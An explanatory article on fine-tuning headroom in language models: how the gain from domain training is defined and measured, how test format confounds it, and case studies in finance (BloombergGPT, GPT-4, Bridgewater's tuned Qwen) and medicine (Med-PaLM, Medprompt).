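# Fine-tuning headroom: whether it grows or shrinks as base models improve

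## What fine-tuning headroom is

Fine-tuning headroom is the amount by which further training in one domain can raise an AI model's performance in that domain. A developer first trains a large language model on a broad mass of text. The same developer or another then trains it further on court opinions, clinical notes or program code, and its score on tests in that domain usually rises. People disagree about whether this gain grows or shrinks as base models improve. General models have overtaken several models built for a single field, and some observers took this as a sign that domain training had less left to add. Others point to strong models that still gain a good deal from it.

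A base model is the model that a round of further training starts from. It may come straight from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous corpus, or it may already be a chat assistant. Many papers use the term only for freshly pretrained models, but for headroom the important thing is to know exactly which model the training started from. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the base model's weights, the numbers that pretraining set. Better prompts and search tools can also raise a score, but they aren't fine-tuning because they don't change the weights.

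Three kinds of fine-tuning come up often. In continued pretraining, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on different text, for example only scientific papers. In supervised training, the developer supplies questions with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program that checks the final result or a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

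All of this takes little compute compared with pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that continued pretraining on scientific papers for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, took about 10% of the compute used to train its base model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, they estimated about 0.1% for the supervised stage and 0.2% for reinforcement learning. Both models date from 2022, so the percentages are only a rough guide to later practice.

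Headroom can now have an exact definition. It is the gain in a domain score that the best fine-tuning within a stated budget adds to a stated base model, under equally good testing of both:

$$H(M, D, B, T) = \max_{f \in F(D,B)} s_T(f(M)) - s_T(M)$$

Here *M* is the base model, *D* the domain, *B* the budget and *T* the test. *F(D,B)* is the set of training recipes in that domain that the budget allows, and *s* is the score. A headroom figure means little unless *M*, *D*, *B* and *T* are all specified. The budget has to cover data and skilled labour as well as compute, since two teams with the same chips but different data can produce very different models. Equally good testing means giving both models the same tools, number of attempts and care over prompts. If the fine-tuned model gets sixty-four tries at each problem and the base model gets one, part of the difference in scores comes from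 the extra tries.

The formula takes the maximum over every recipe that a budget allows, and nobody ever runs them all. A published gain is therefore a lower bound on the headroom at that budget, and a disappointing gain may only show that the team chose a poor recipe. Davidson and colleagues likewise treat the results of dangerous-capability tests as lower bounds on what a model can do, because later techniques may get more out of it.

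### Which comparison measures headroom

A specialist model is one trained mainly for one domain or given extra training in it. A generalist model is one built for broad use and not adapted to that domain. Reports on specialists' performance tend to conflate three comparisons that measure different things.

Only a paired comparison, between a specialist and its own base model, measures headroom. The two models differ only in the fine-tuning, so the gap between them is what the fine-tuning added. Comparing a specialist with a generalist from the same period can help someone decide which to buy that year, but the two usually differ in size and pretraining data as well as in domain training, and the gap reflects all of these differences. If the generalist is from a year or two later, the gap also reflects general progress.

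An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. An old base model scores 40% on a test of some professional skill, and its specialist scores 60%. Later a new generalist arrives and scores 70% with no domain training at all. The specialist is now obsolete, and anyone who needs the work done should switch. BloombergGPT, a finance model that GPT-4 overtook, has often served as a real case of this kind. It is tempting to conclude that domain training has stopped being worth much. But write the later comparison out:

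$$60 - 70 = (60 - 40) - (70 - 40) = 20 - 30$$

The specialist trails the new generalist by 10 points because fine-tuning added 20 points to the old base, its full headroom, while the new base model scores 30 points higher than the old one. (For simplicity, assume that the specialist used the best recipe its budget allowed.) This deficit doesn't depend on how much fine-tuning would add to the new generalist. The gain could be anywhere from zero to the full 30 points that remain on the test, and the specialist would be just as obsolete. Measuring it requires fine-tuning the new model and testing it.

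When a new general model overtakes an older specialist, that is weak evidence that fine-tuning headroom has shrunk. The new model could have pulled ahead because its larger training corpus contained more of the domain, leaving less for domain training to teach. That may well be true in some fields. But the new model could also have pulled ahead because it is better at learning from domain data.

A model's score before fine-tuning can be a poor guide to its score afterward. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared the Qwen 1.5, Llama 2 and Pythia model families on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly best for their pretraining compute, while every Pythia model did no better than chance. After the same modest amount of fine-tuning,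 all three families followed much the same curve of score against pretraining compute.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They call a model's score after benchmark-specific fine-tuning its potential, and they warn that the model that scores best before tuning may not score best after it. When they ranked the models by untuned score, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 (a tau of 1 means identical order). When they ranked them by potential, the average rose to 0.76. Among freshly pretrained models, those that predicted text better before any fine-tuning tended to score higher after it. So a base model's general strength carries over into its tuned score, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they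 tried. This doesn't settle whether stronger models have more headroom, because headroom is the difference between potential and the untuned score, and the untuned score also depends on other things.

### Points, log-odds, errors and cost

Suppose someone fine-tunes the new generalist in the invented example, and its score rises from 70% to 85%. Did headroom grow or shrink?

| Unit | Old base, 40% to 60% | New base, 70% to 85% | Headroom |
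|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 15 | shrank |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.89 | grew |
| Share of errors removed | one third | one half | grew |

Both answers are arithmetically correct. The log-odds of a success rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is zero at 50% and approaches negative infinity near 0% and positive infinity near 100%, so it doesn't compress gains at either end. The share of errors removed is a third for the old specialist, which cut the failure rate from 60% to 40%, and half for the new one, which cut it from 30% to 15%.

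The new specialist would need to score 90% for headroom to have held steady in points, 84% in log-odds, and 80% in share of errors. A score of 82% would therefore count as growth in share of errors but as decline in points and log-odds. People who disagree about whether headroom is shrinking may agree on the results and only be using different units.

Percentage points are easy to understand, and for a fixed workload they measure how many more tasks the fine-tuned model gets right. They are poor for comparing weak base models with strong ones, because a base at 40% can gain at most 60 points and a base at 90% can gain at most ten. On any fixed test, headroom in points must shrink once base models get good enough, however well the training works, so the decline may reflect only the test's maximum score.

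Log-odds have some theory behind them. Item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to put pupils and questions on one scale, commonly models the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve. In the two-parameter version,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

where *θ* is the ability of the test-taker, *b* the difficulty of the question and *a* how sharply the question separates strong from weak. On a single question the same gain in ability then produces the same gain in log-odds wherever the test-taker started. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fits this model to the results of 102 language models, so the approach has at least a precedent in the field. On a whole test with easy and hard questions mixed, the relation holds only roughly.

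The share of errors removed is the natural unit when each failure costs money, as in checking contracts. It is nearly useless when success rates are close to zero. A model that goes from 1% to 3% on a very hard task triples its successes, a gain of 1.12 in log-odds, but removes only 2% of its errors. This matters for dangerous tasks, where the interesting changes often begin near zero.

Log-odds can also mislead when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right to 99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, almost as much as the old specialist's whole improvement, even though the difference is a single question. Flawed questions also distort the measured gain. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, so a new specialist that rises from 70% to 85% has removed three quarters of the removable errors, not the half that a naive count gives.

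A test's floor can distort the comparison more than its ceiling. So far, guessing has earned nothing on the invented test, but suppose it is multiple choice with four options, so that blind guessing scores 25%. If a model either has the answer or picks at random, the same scores imply that the old base has 20% of the answers and its specialist about 47%, while the new base has 60% and its specialist 80%. The gain in log-odds is then 1.25 for the old model and 0.98 for the new one, so headroom shrank rather than grew. The share of errors removed is still a third for the old model and half for the new one, because the correction scales all the error rates by the same factor. Anyone who reports a trend in log-odds on multiple-choice tests should correct for guessing first, or at least check that the trend holds after the correction.

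Headroom is even harder to judge when a base model scores at chance, because the score doesn't show how close the model is to being able to do the task. Two such models can have very different headroom. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models needed about 10²² floating-point operations of pretraining to rise above chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, models rose above chance from about 6 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth as much. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this effect to forecast when an ability will emerge. It fine-tunes models that don't yet show the ability, and uses the results to predict the scale at which stronger models will show it when given a few examples in the prompt.

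A fourth measure is the fine-tuning budget needed to reach a fixed score. In the example, reaching 60% takes the specialist's whole budget when starting from the old base and none of it when starting from the new one. The budget needed can fall either because fine-tuning adds more or because the base starts closer to the target, so this measure does not isolate headroom. Still, it is often what a buyer or an attacker wants to know.

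Davidson and colleagues use a related measure, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model with pretraining compute *C*, record its score with the improvement, estimate the compute *C′* needed to reach that score without it, and report *C′/C*. This ratio makes gains on different tests comparable. Points alone cannot, because five points on one test may reflect a much larger improvement than five on another. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which include prompting and tool use as well as fine-tuning, had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five.

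But the ratio becomes very large when extra pretraining barely improves the score. For Minerva's fine-tuning on a hard mathematics benchmark, a direct comparison of models supports a gain of more than 67, while a fitted curve gives 1,700. The paper acknowledges that some of its curve-based estimates look implausibly high. It also notes that the gain from a technique may rise or fall with model size, and it does not extrapolate to larger models. These estimates show that fine-tuning in 2023 improved scores with far less compute than extra pretraining would have needed, but they don't show whether that advantage grows or shrinks as base models improve.

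### Familiarity with the test format

Part of a measured gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the test format rather than the domain. A model trained on few multiple-choice questions will do badly on a multiple-choice law exam, no matter how much legal text it was trained on. Training it on multiple-choice questions about other subjects can raise its law score without teaching it any law.

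Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how large this effect can be by comparing 56 pretrained models, split into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report mixing instructions and question-and-answer material into pretraining. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

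To check that the format was responsible, they used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which candidate answer it rates as the most probable continuation. Newer and older models were level when scored that way. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. When they scored MMLU by probable continuations instead, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The newer models had got better at multiple choice, but there was little sign that they knew more.

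The older models gained much more from the same fine-tuning, and some that had started at chance made double-digit improvements. Headroom therefore appears to shrink from one generation to the next, but on MMLU much of the decline was in the gain from learning the format, which the newer models had already learned during pretraining. We can infer rather little from it about whether a strong base model can still acquire knowledge or skill that it lacks. GSM8K is less clear, since models presumably learn some mathematics, as well as the style of the answers, from 600,000 worked problems.

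Wang and Heckel (2026) found something similar for reinforcement learning in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, beat their base by 27 points on average in direct testing. The researchers then gave every model, including the base, a short round of reinforcement learning, first on one labelled example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, using the model's own majority vote as the reward. The gap almost vanished, although versions trained on the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. That conclusion is open to question, because the short round is itself fine-tuning, and practising on the test questions may improve more than format. But the experiment does show that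 most of the 27 points could be gained with almost no labelled data.

A base model can also score low because the test is unnecessarily demanding. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tracked OLMo 7B through its training and found that it could choose the right answer to an analogy earlier than it could produce one unaided. Fine-tuning that closes such a gap brings out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation. The best safeguard is to train the base model lightly in the test's format, or use an easier format, and to report the gain over that baseline as well as the gain over the untouched model.

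### Inability arguments

Headroom matters for safety because developers use a model's low scores to justify releasing it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes an inability argument as the claim that a system cannot do some dangerous thing even without safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, so a low score before fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model will remain incapable. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks for evidence that the model fails even after fine-tuning for the task, that it will still fail if people modify it after release, and that it is far from success to begin with. The inability margin is the distance between the model's measured score and the capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Suppose that the invented test measured a dangerous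 skill and that the threshold were 80%. The new generalist, at 70% untuned, would have a margin of 10 points and a headroom of 15. A developer who had taken the obsolete specialist as proof that domain training no longer adds much would have released a model that others could fine-tune past the threshold.

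## Finance: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model for finance. Bloomberg trained it from scratch, whereas many specialist models start from a finished general model. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) report in *BloombergGPT* that the training corpus combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, including Wikipedia, books and public web pages. Most of the financial text, 298 billion tokens, came from websites that Bloomberg had picked out as financially relevant. News, company filings and press releases supplied most of the rest, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only about 5 billion tokens.

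Bloomberg wanted the best model for finance that was still competent at everything else, but the supply of financial text limited how much data it could use. Under the scaling rules that Wu and colleagues followed, they needed more than 1.1 trillion tokens to match their computing budget. They could have added general text to reach that total, but they wanted finance to make up at least half of the mixture. The final model has 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens, which took about 53 days on 512 GPUs.

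"BloombergGPT: A Large Language Model for Finance" compares BloombergGPT with three general models whose weights were available, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tests and a close second on the fifth. Its average was 62.5, against 54.4 for BLOOM, the best of the others. It led by 22 points on FiQA, a test of sentiment in financial news and microblogs, but by less than one point on Financial PhraseBank, another sentiment test.

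BloombergGPT's lead was larger still on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tasks, where it averaged 62 against OPT's 36, but this lead is harder to interpret. One task was to judge whether a news story would raise, lower or leave unchanged investors' confidence in a company. The three general models scored between 14 and 21, while picking among the three labels at random should score about 33. Scores that far below chance suggest a failure to use the labels properly, which is different from a lack of financial knowledge. Wu and colleagues also think BloombergGPT's training corpus probably included the texts in these tasks, without their labels.

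A test of plain text prediction avoids the problem with labels. BloombergGPT predicted financial documents from after its training period better than the other three models did, and its lead was largest on company filings. Filings are public, but they usually circulate as PDFs, so Wu and colleagues suspect that other developers left them out of their corpora. If so, the financial corpus helped most with the kind of document that general training data covered least.

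### GPT-4 on the same tasks

OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on eight financial datasets, five of which Bloomberg had also used. Its scores for BloombergGPT came from Bloomberg's paper. For each dataset, it also included a much smaller model trained for that one task.

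| Task | Best of NeoX, OPT, BLOOM | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Financial PhraseBank) | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment (FiQA) | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | – | – | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Headline classification | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Entity recognition | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Relation extraction | – | – | 30 | 47 | 56 |
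| FinQA | – | – | 64 | 78 | 69 |
| ConvFinQA | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

The scores for FinQA and ConvFinQA are percentages of correct answers. The others are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model raises false alarms or misses cases. Where Li and colleagues tried several prompts, the table gives the best result.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five shared tasks, by 35 points on Financial PhraseBank and 33 on ConvFinQA, and even ChatGPT beat BloombergGPT on three. ConvFinQA asks a series of questions about a company's earnings report, each building on the ones before. Bloomberg put the correct answers to earlier questions into the prompt, while Li and colleagues used the model's own answers, so an early mistake could affect later ones. GPT-4 therefore won on what was probably the harder version. Its four-point lead on headlines is less certain, because Li and colleagues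 used a version of the data with six categories and Bloomberg used nine. The public datasets had also been online for some time, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data.

GPT-4 scored below BloombergGPT on entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements. A conditional random field, a statistical method for labelling sequences that long predates large language models, did far better than both, scoring 83 after training on similar agreements. It scored only 17 after training on general text. Small fine-tuned models also beat GPT-4 by about nine points on both headlines and relation extraction, which involves identifying how two entities in a company filing are connected.

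GPT-4 did best on tasks that involved calculation. FinQA questions require some arithmetic on figures from an earnings report, such as working out a growth rate. Without any worked examples, GPT-4 scored 69%, the same as FinQANet, a small model fine-tuned for the test. When Li and colleagues had it write out its reasoning, it reached 78%. On problems with more than two steps, even ChatGPT beat FinQANet, by 32% to 23%. Finance professionals score 91% on the whole test.

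### What the comparison measures

Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from random weights on a mix of financial and general text throughout, so there is no base model to compare it with. To isolate what the financial text added, Bloomberg would have needed a model with the same design and training compute, trained only on general text. OPT was closest in size but used 0.69 times as much compute. BLOOM shared BloombergGPT's architecture but had more than three times as many parameters, and only about a third of its training data was English.

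GPT-4 is even less closely matched to BloombergGPT. Wu and colleagues put BloombergGPT's training at 2.36 × 10²³ floating-point operations. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵, nearly ninety times as much. GPT-4 also had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, while BloombergGPT was trained only to predict text. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may perform better because they are larger. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences.

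Treating the financial text as a compute-equivalent gain gives a very rough range for its value. BloombergGPT beat BLOOM on the public tests although BLOOM had used 2.24 times as much compute, and it lost to GPT-4, which had used nearly ninety times as much. If financial text and compute were the only differences, the text would have been worth more than a doubling of compute and less than a ninetyfold increase. There were other differences, so even this wide range is doubtful. But it would explain how domain data could have been a good investment for a company with Bloomberg's budget and still not have been enough to match a general training run on OpenAI's scale.

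BloombergGPT beat three general models, but the best general models of 2023 beat it on most of the tasks they shared. Lin, He and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the result when they write, in *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents*, that BloombergGPT "proved that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks". Neither Bloomberg nor Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on Bloomberg's corpus, so people are also wrong to conclude from GPT-4's win that domain training had little left to add.

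If anything, their results hint at headroom above GPT-4 on some tasks. If someone had fine-tuned GPT-4 on the small models' labelled examples and it had at least matched those models, it would have gained at least about 9 points on headlines, 9 on relation extraction and 26 on entity recognition. The assumption that it would match them is unproven but reasonable, since a large model can usually learn a labelling task that a small one can learn.

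A good part of such a gain would come from learning the annotators' conventions. Wu and colleagues give the invented headline "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". A model has to decide whether to mark "Mr. Musk" or just "Musk", and whether "Bloomberg" counts when it is only the news agency reporting the story. It can know the companies well and still lose points by answering differently from the annotators. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples teaches these conventions more thoroughly than twenty examples in a prompt. This is useful to a firm that needs consistent labels, but it is weak evidence that the model lacked knowledge of finance.

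### A finance model against its own base

By 2026 companies were fine-tuning open models for finance and reporting the base model's score alongside the fine-tuned one. Fastino Labs (2026) used an automated agent to fine-tune Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from Nvidia, in less than ten hours. Accuracy on FinQA rose from 15.9% to 59.2%, a gain of 43 points, or 2.0 in log-odds. This removed about half of the errors.

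This large gain may overstate the headroom on a recent base model, because the base score looks suspiciously low. In 2023 ChatGPT scored 49% on the same benchmark with no examples in the prompt, and people without financial training score 51%. It would be odd for a 2026 model to be so much worse at arithmetic on an earnings report. It seems more likely that the scoring program rejected the format of many of the untuned model's answers, or that the prompt suited the model badly. The tuned score is also below the 69% that GPT-4 reached without examples three years earlier, although differences in prompting make that comparison rough.

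Fastino reports that the gains carried over to related tasks on which the agent hadn't trained the model, and takes this as proof of general ability in the domain. The transfer is evidence against simple memorisation of FinQA, but the model may have learned the answer format instead. A model that has learned to end with a single clean number will do better on any test that requires one. Training the untuned Nemotron lightly on the answer format alone would show how much of the 43 points came from better financial ability. The figure comes from a press release by the company that sells the fine-tuning agent.

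### Fine-tuning on one firm's data

BloombergGPT learned mostly from text that anyone could have collected with enough effort. A firm may have better prospects with information that never appears in public. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor's *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (2026), a Financial Times article carried in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan, asks whether smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's note on the article, suggests that fine-tuning for a single firm could bring more lasting advantages than fine-tuning for a whole profession. The note gives the article's two examples. A hedge fund trained a model on its investment professionals' work and cut errors by almost 30% compared with frontier models, at a fourteenth of the cost. A version of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, tuned for legal work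 matched a frontier model at an eleventh of the cost.

The hedge fund Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes six routine tasks from an investor's day, such as deciding whether a news article is worth reading, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, or where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers. They could make these judgments easily but had trouble explaining them.

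Collecting their judgments was the difficult part. According to The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*, the team first paid outside contractors to label documents, but many of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained a first model on these flawed labels and had it judge the same documents. To limit the use of expensive experts, an investor reviewed and settled only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, mainly with reinforcement learning.

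The tuned model reached 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for GPT 5.5, the best frontier model in the test. Its error rate was 15.3% rather than 21.8%, which is the reduction of almost 30% in the CMS note. It also cost nearly fourteen times less to run. These figures compare a tuned Qwen with an untuned GPT, so the 6.5-point lead doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improves either model. The gain over untuned Qwen may well have been larger. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own edition of the report, mentions "a massive jump" after a first, standard round of reinforcement learning, though the model was still below the 80% that the investors wanted.

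Su and colleagues took more care than many vendors to test the frontier models fairly. The five models scored between 46% and 50% with a prompt that only stated the task, and between 74% and 78% with instructions from Bridgewater's experts and better-framed questions. If the team had used only the simple prompt, it could have reported a lead of more than 34 points, most of which would have come from not explaining the task properly to the frontier models.

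This kind of advantage could plausibly last, because the labels record the preferences of particular investors, which a general model can't learn from any amount of public text. The frontier scores fit that account: Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 77.2% with the expert prompt, and Opus 4.8, from May, scored 78.0%. But three months is a short time to look for a trend. A stronger base model might also infer more from the same instructions, which would shrink the tuned Qwen's lead, or learn more from the same labels, which would reward a new round of fine-tuning. The evidence so far comes from an internal test, and The Decoder points out that both companies have an interest in the result.

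The legal example has little to do with private data. Its figures match those in *Open Source Agents Frontier Advisors*, a post by Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open models. Fireworks trained Kimi K2.6 on records of work on the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of law-firm tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. The tuned model met every item on the graders' checklist in 15 of 100 tasks, at a cost of $84. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, at a cost of $954. These are the costs of running the 100 tasks, though CMS takes the one-eleventh ratio to be a share of the cost of training a frontier model. A difference of one task in 100 could easily be due to chance, so the notable result is the saving, which doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improved K2.6.

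Results from other tests can't reliably fill that gap, because scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the set-up. Kimi, the model's developer, cites a test by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis in which untuned K2.6 completed none of the tasks and its successor, K3, completed 26.7%. Subtracting that zero from Fireworks' 15 would give a headroom of 15 points, but Artificial Analysis gave the models only a minimal set of tools. Harvey has fine-tuned K3 itself and reports that the share of held-out tasks completed almost doubled, a gain of 9 percentage points. Untuned K3 must therefore have completed roughly 10% in Harvey's test, much less than the 26.7% that Artificial Analysis recorded.

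In Harvey's paired comparison, a newer and much stronger base model still gained from domain training. The gain was about 0.75 in log-odds on held-out tasks, but only 0.2 on the benchmark's contract tasks, where the score rose 2 percentage points from about 10%. Harvey built the benchmark and reported both results itself.

Thomson Reuters reported a more modest gain from training on its own archive. It continued pretraining Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model from Alibaba, on less than a tenth of its proprietary content, then used hundreds of legal and tax experts in the later stages of fine-tuning and in evaluation. By its own figures, the average score on legal tests rose from 72.7 to 75.2. The untuned Qwen had already beaten Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 67.7, so most of the tuned model's lead over Haiku came from the choice of base. A large private archive may add little to a test score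 if public text already covers most of what is tested, and the 2.5-point gain fits that explanation. Bridgewater's set of labels was much smaller, but it recorded exactly the judgments that its test required.

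## Medicine: Med-PaLM and GPT-4

Specialist and generalist models are easier to compare in medicine than in finance because developers kept testing them on the same exam, MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, and asks for the most likely cause. The usual test has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%. Google Research gives the pass mark as about 60%.

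In late 2022 the best score was 50.3%, from PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter specialist model trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues then tested Flan-PaLM in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). Flan-PaLM is a version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, fine-tuned to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks. With five solved questions in the prompt, it scored 60.3%. Having it write out its reasoning made no difference, but when the researchers had it reason through each question eleven times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 67.6%. This general-purpose model therefore beat the best specialist model by 17 points, though it was also 200 times larger.

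Google has often credited Med-PaLM, its first medical model, with passing the exam with a score of 67.2%. But Singhal and colleagues built Med-PaLM to write better answers to patients' questions. They left Flan-PaLM's weights unchanged and used 40 example answers from clinicians to train only 100 vectors that go in front of every prompt, which barely counts as fine-tuning. The 67.2% comes from a side experiment in which they trained such vectors on multiple-choice questions instead. Flan-PaLM had scored 67.6% with the same kind of prompting, so the medical tuning did not improve the exam score.

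Tuning on forty examples had a large effect on long answers. Clinicians judged 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers to be in line with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's and 92.9% of those written by other clinicians. The examples presumably taught the model how to answer a patient in a way that doctors approve of, using knowledge it already had, since so few examples can't have taught it much medicine.

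Singhal and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM at three sizes. On MedQA, general instruction tuning added 9.7 points to the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.2 to the 62-billion one and 1.4 to the largest. This may show headroom shrinking as the base improves, but the tuning wasn't medical, and the smallest PaLM started at chance, so it may mostly have learned the format. On PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts, the gains were 34, 19 and 24 points, so they didn't shrink steadily with size.

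### What Med-PaLM 2 owed to its base

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. Its best score was 86.5%, more than 19 points above Med-PaLM's. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) describe three changes in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. They started from a better base model, PaLM 2. They fine-tuned the model itself, rather than a few vectors, on about 193,000 exam questions and 64 examples of long answers. They also devised a more elaborate prompting method called ensemble refinement, in which the model first writes eleven answers to a question. It is then given all eleven and asked for an improved answer, 33 times over. The most common improved answer becomes the final one, so each question takes 44 calls to the model.

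Med-PaLM 2 scored 83.7% with reasoning and eleven votes, the same method that had given Flan-PaLM 67.6%. The new base and the medical fine-tuning together therefore account for 16.1 points of the improvement. Ensemble refinement, the new prompting method, added 1.7 points, bringing the score to 85.4%. The 86.5% score came from a separate version that the team had fine-tuned only on MedQA, so the narrower tuning added about 1.1 points.

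Dividing those 16 points between the base model and the medical tuning would require PaLM 2's score with the same prompts and no medical tuning, which the main results don't include. Indirect evidence suggests that the base model contributed most of them. Medical tuning had not improved Flan-PaLM's exam score, though that tuning was far lighter. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to be an assistant, scored 86.1% with five examples in the prompt. General pretraining could evidently bring a model to this level in 2023, but this doesn't show that it had done so for PaLM 2.

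Med-PaLM 2's low score on PubMedQA is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps, because much of the shortfall came from the prompt. The team left PubMedQA out of the fine-tuning, though they used every other multiple-choice set that had training questions. With ensemble refinement, Med-PaLM 2 scored only 75.0%, below Flan-PaLM's 79.0%, and Singhal and colleagues blame the missing training data. But the same model scored 79.2% with a few plain examples and 81.8% with a better prompt and voting.

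Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4-base was only 0.4 points, or about five questions, which is effectively a tie. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature Medicine* version of the paper, gives 95% confidence intervals of 84.5 to 88.3 for Med-PaLM 2 and 84.1 to 88.0 for GPT-4-base.

The public version of GPT-4 scored lower, at 81.4%. OpenAI's later training, which made the model a better assistant, seems to have lowered its score on this exam by almost five points. This complicates any measurement of headroom that starts from a chat model, because medical fine-tuning of the public GPT-4 might have gained several points just by restoring what that training had suppressed.

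### How Medprompt works

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), based mainly at OpenAI's partner Microsoft, studied how much prompting alone could improve GPT-4's performance in medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* describes their method, Medprompt, which brought GPT-4 to 90.2% on MedQA, the first score above 90%.

The method uses MedQA's training questions, which come with an answer key. A small model first converts each question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that questions with similar meanings get similar vectors. GPT-4 then writes out its reasoning and picks an answer. The program stores the question, its vector and the reasoning if the answer is right, and discards the question otherwise, since the reasoning behind a wrong answer is probably unsound. Some bad reasoning still gets through because it can reach the right answer by luck.

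When a test question *Q* arrives, the program converts it into a vector too and looks for the five stored questions *q* at the smallest distance from it:

$$d(q,Q) = 1 - \frac{v_q \cdot v_Q}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_Q\rVert}$$

The distance is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The five stored questions go into the prompt together with GPT-4's own reasoning about them, followed by the test question. GPT-4 imitates the examples, reasons in writing and chooses an option. The program runs this five times, shuffling the order of the options each time, and takes the most common answer. GPT-4 slightly favours certain positions in a list, and shuffling keeps this bias from repeatedly favouring the same answer.

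Nori and colleagues added these components one at a time to measure each one's effect. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, while worked examples and shuffled voting added 2.2 each. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, self-written reasoning and no voting. Picking similar examples for each question and voting together added another 3.3 points, so picking similar examples probably added about one point. All these figures are approximate because each component's effect depends on which ones are already in place.

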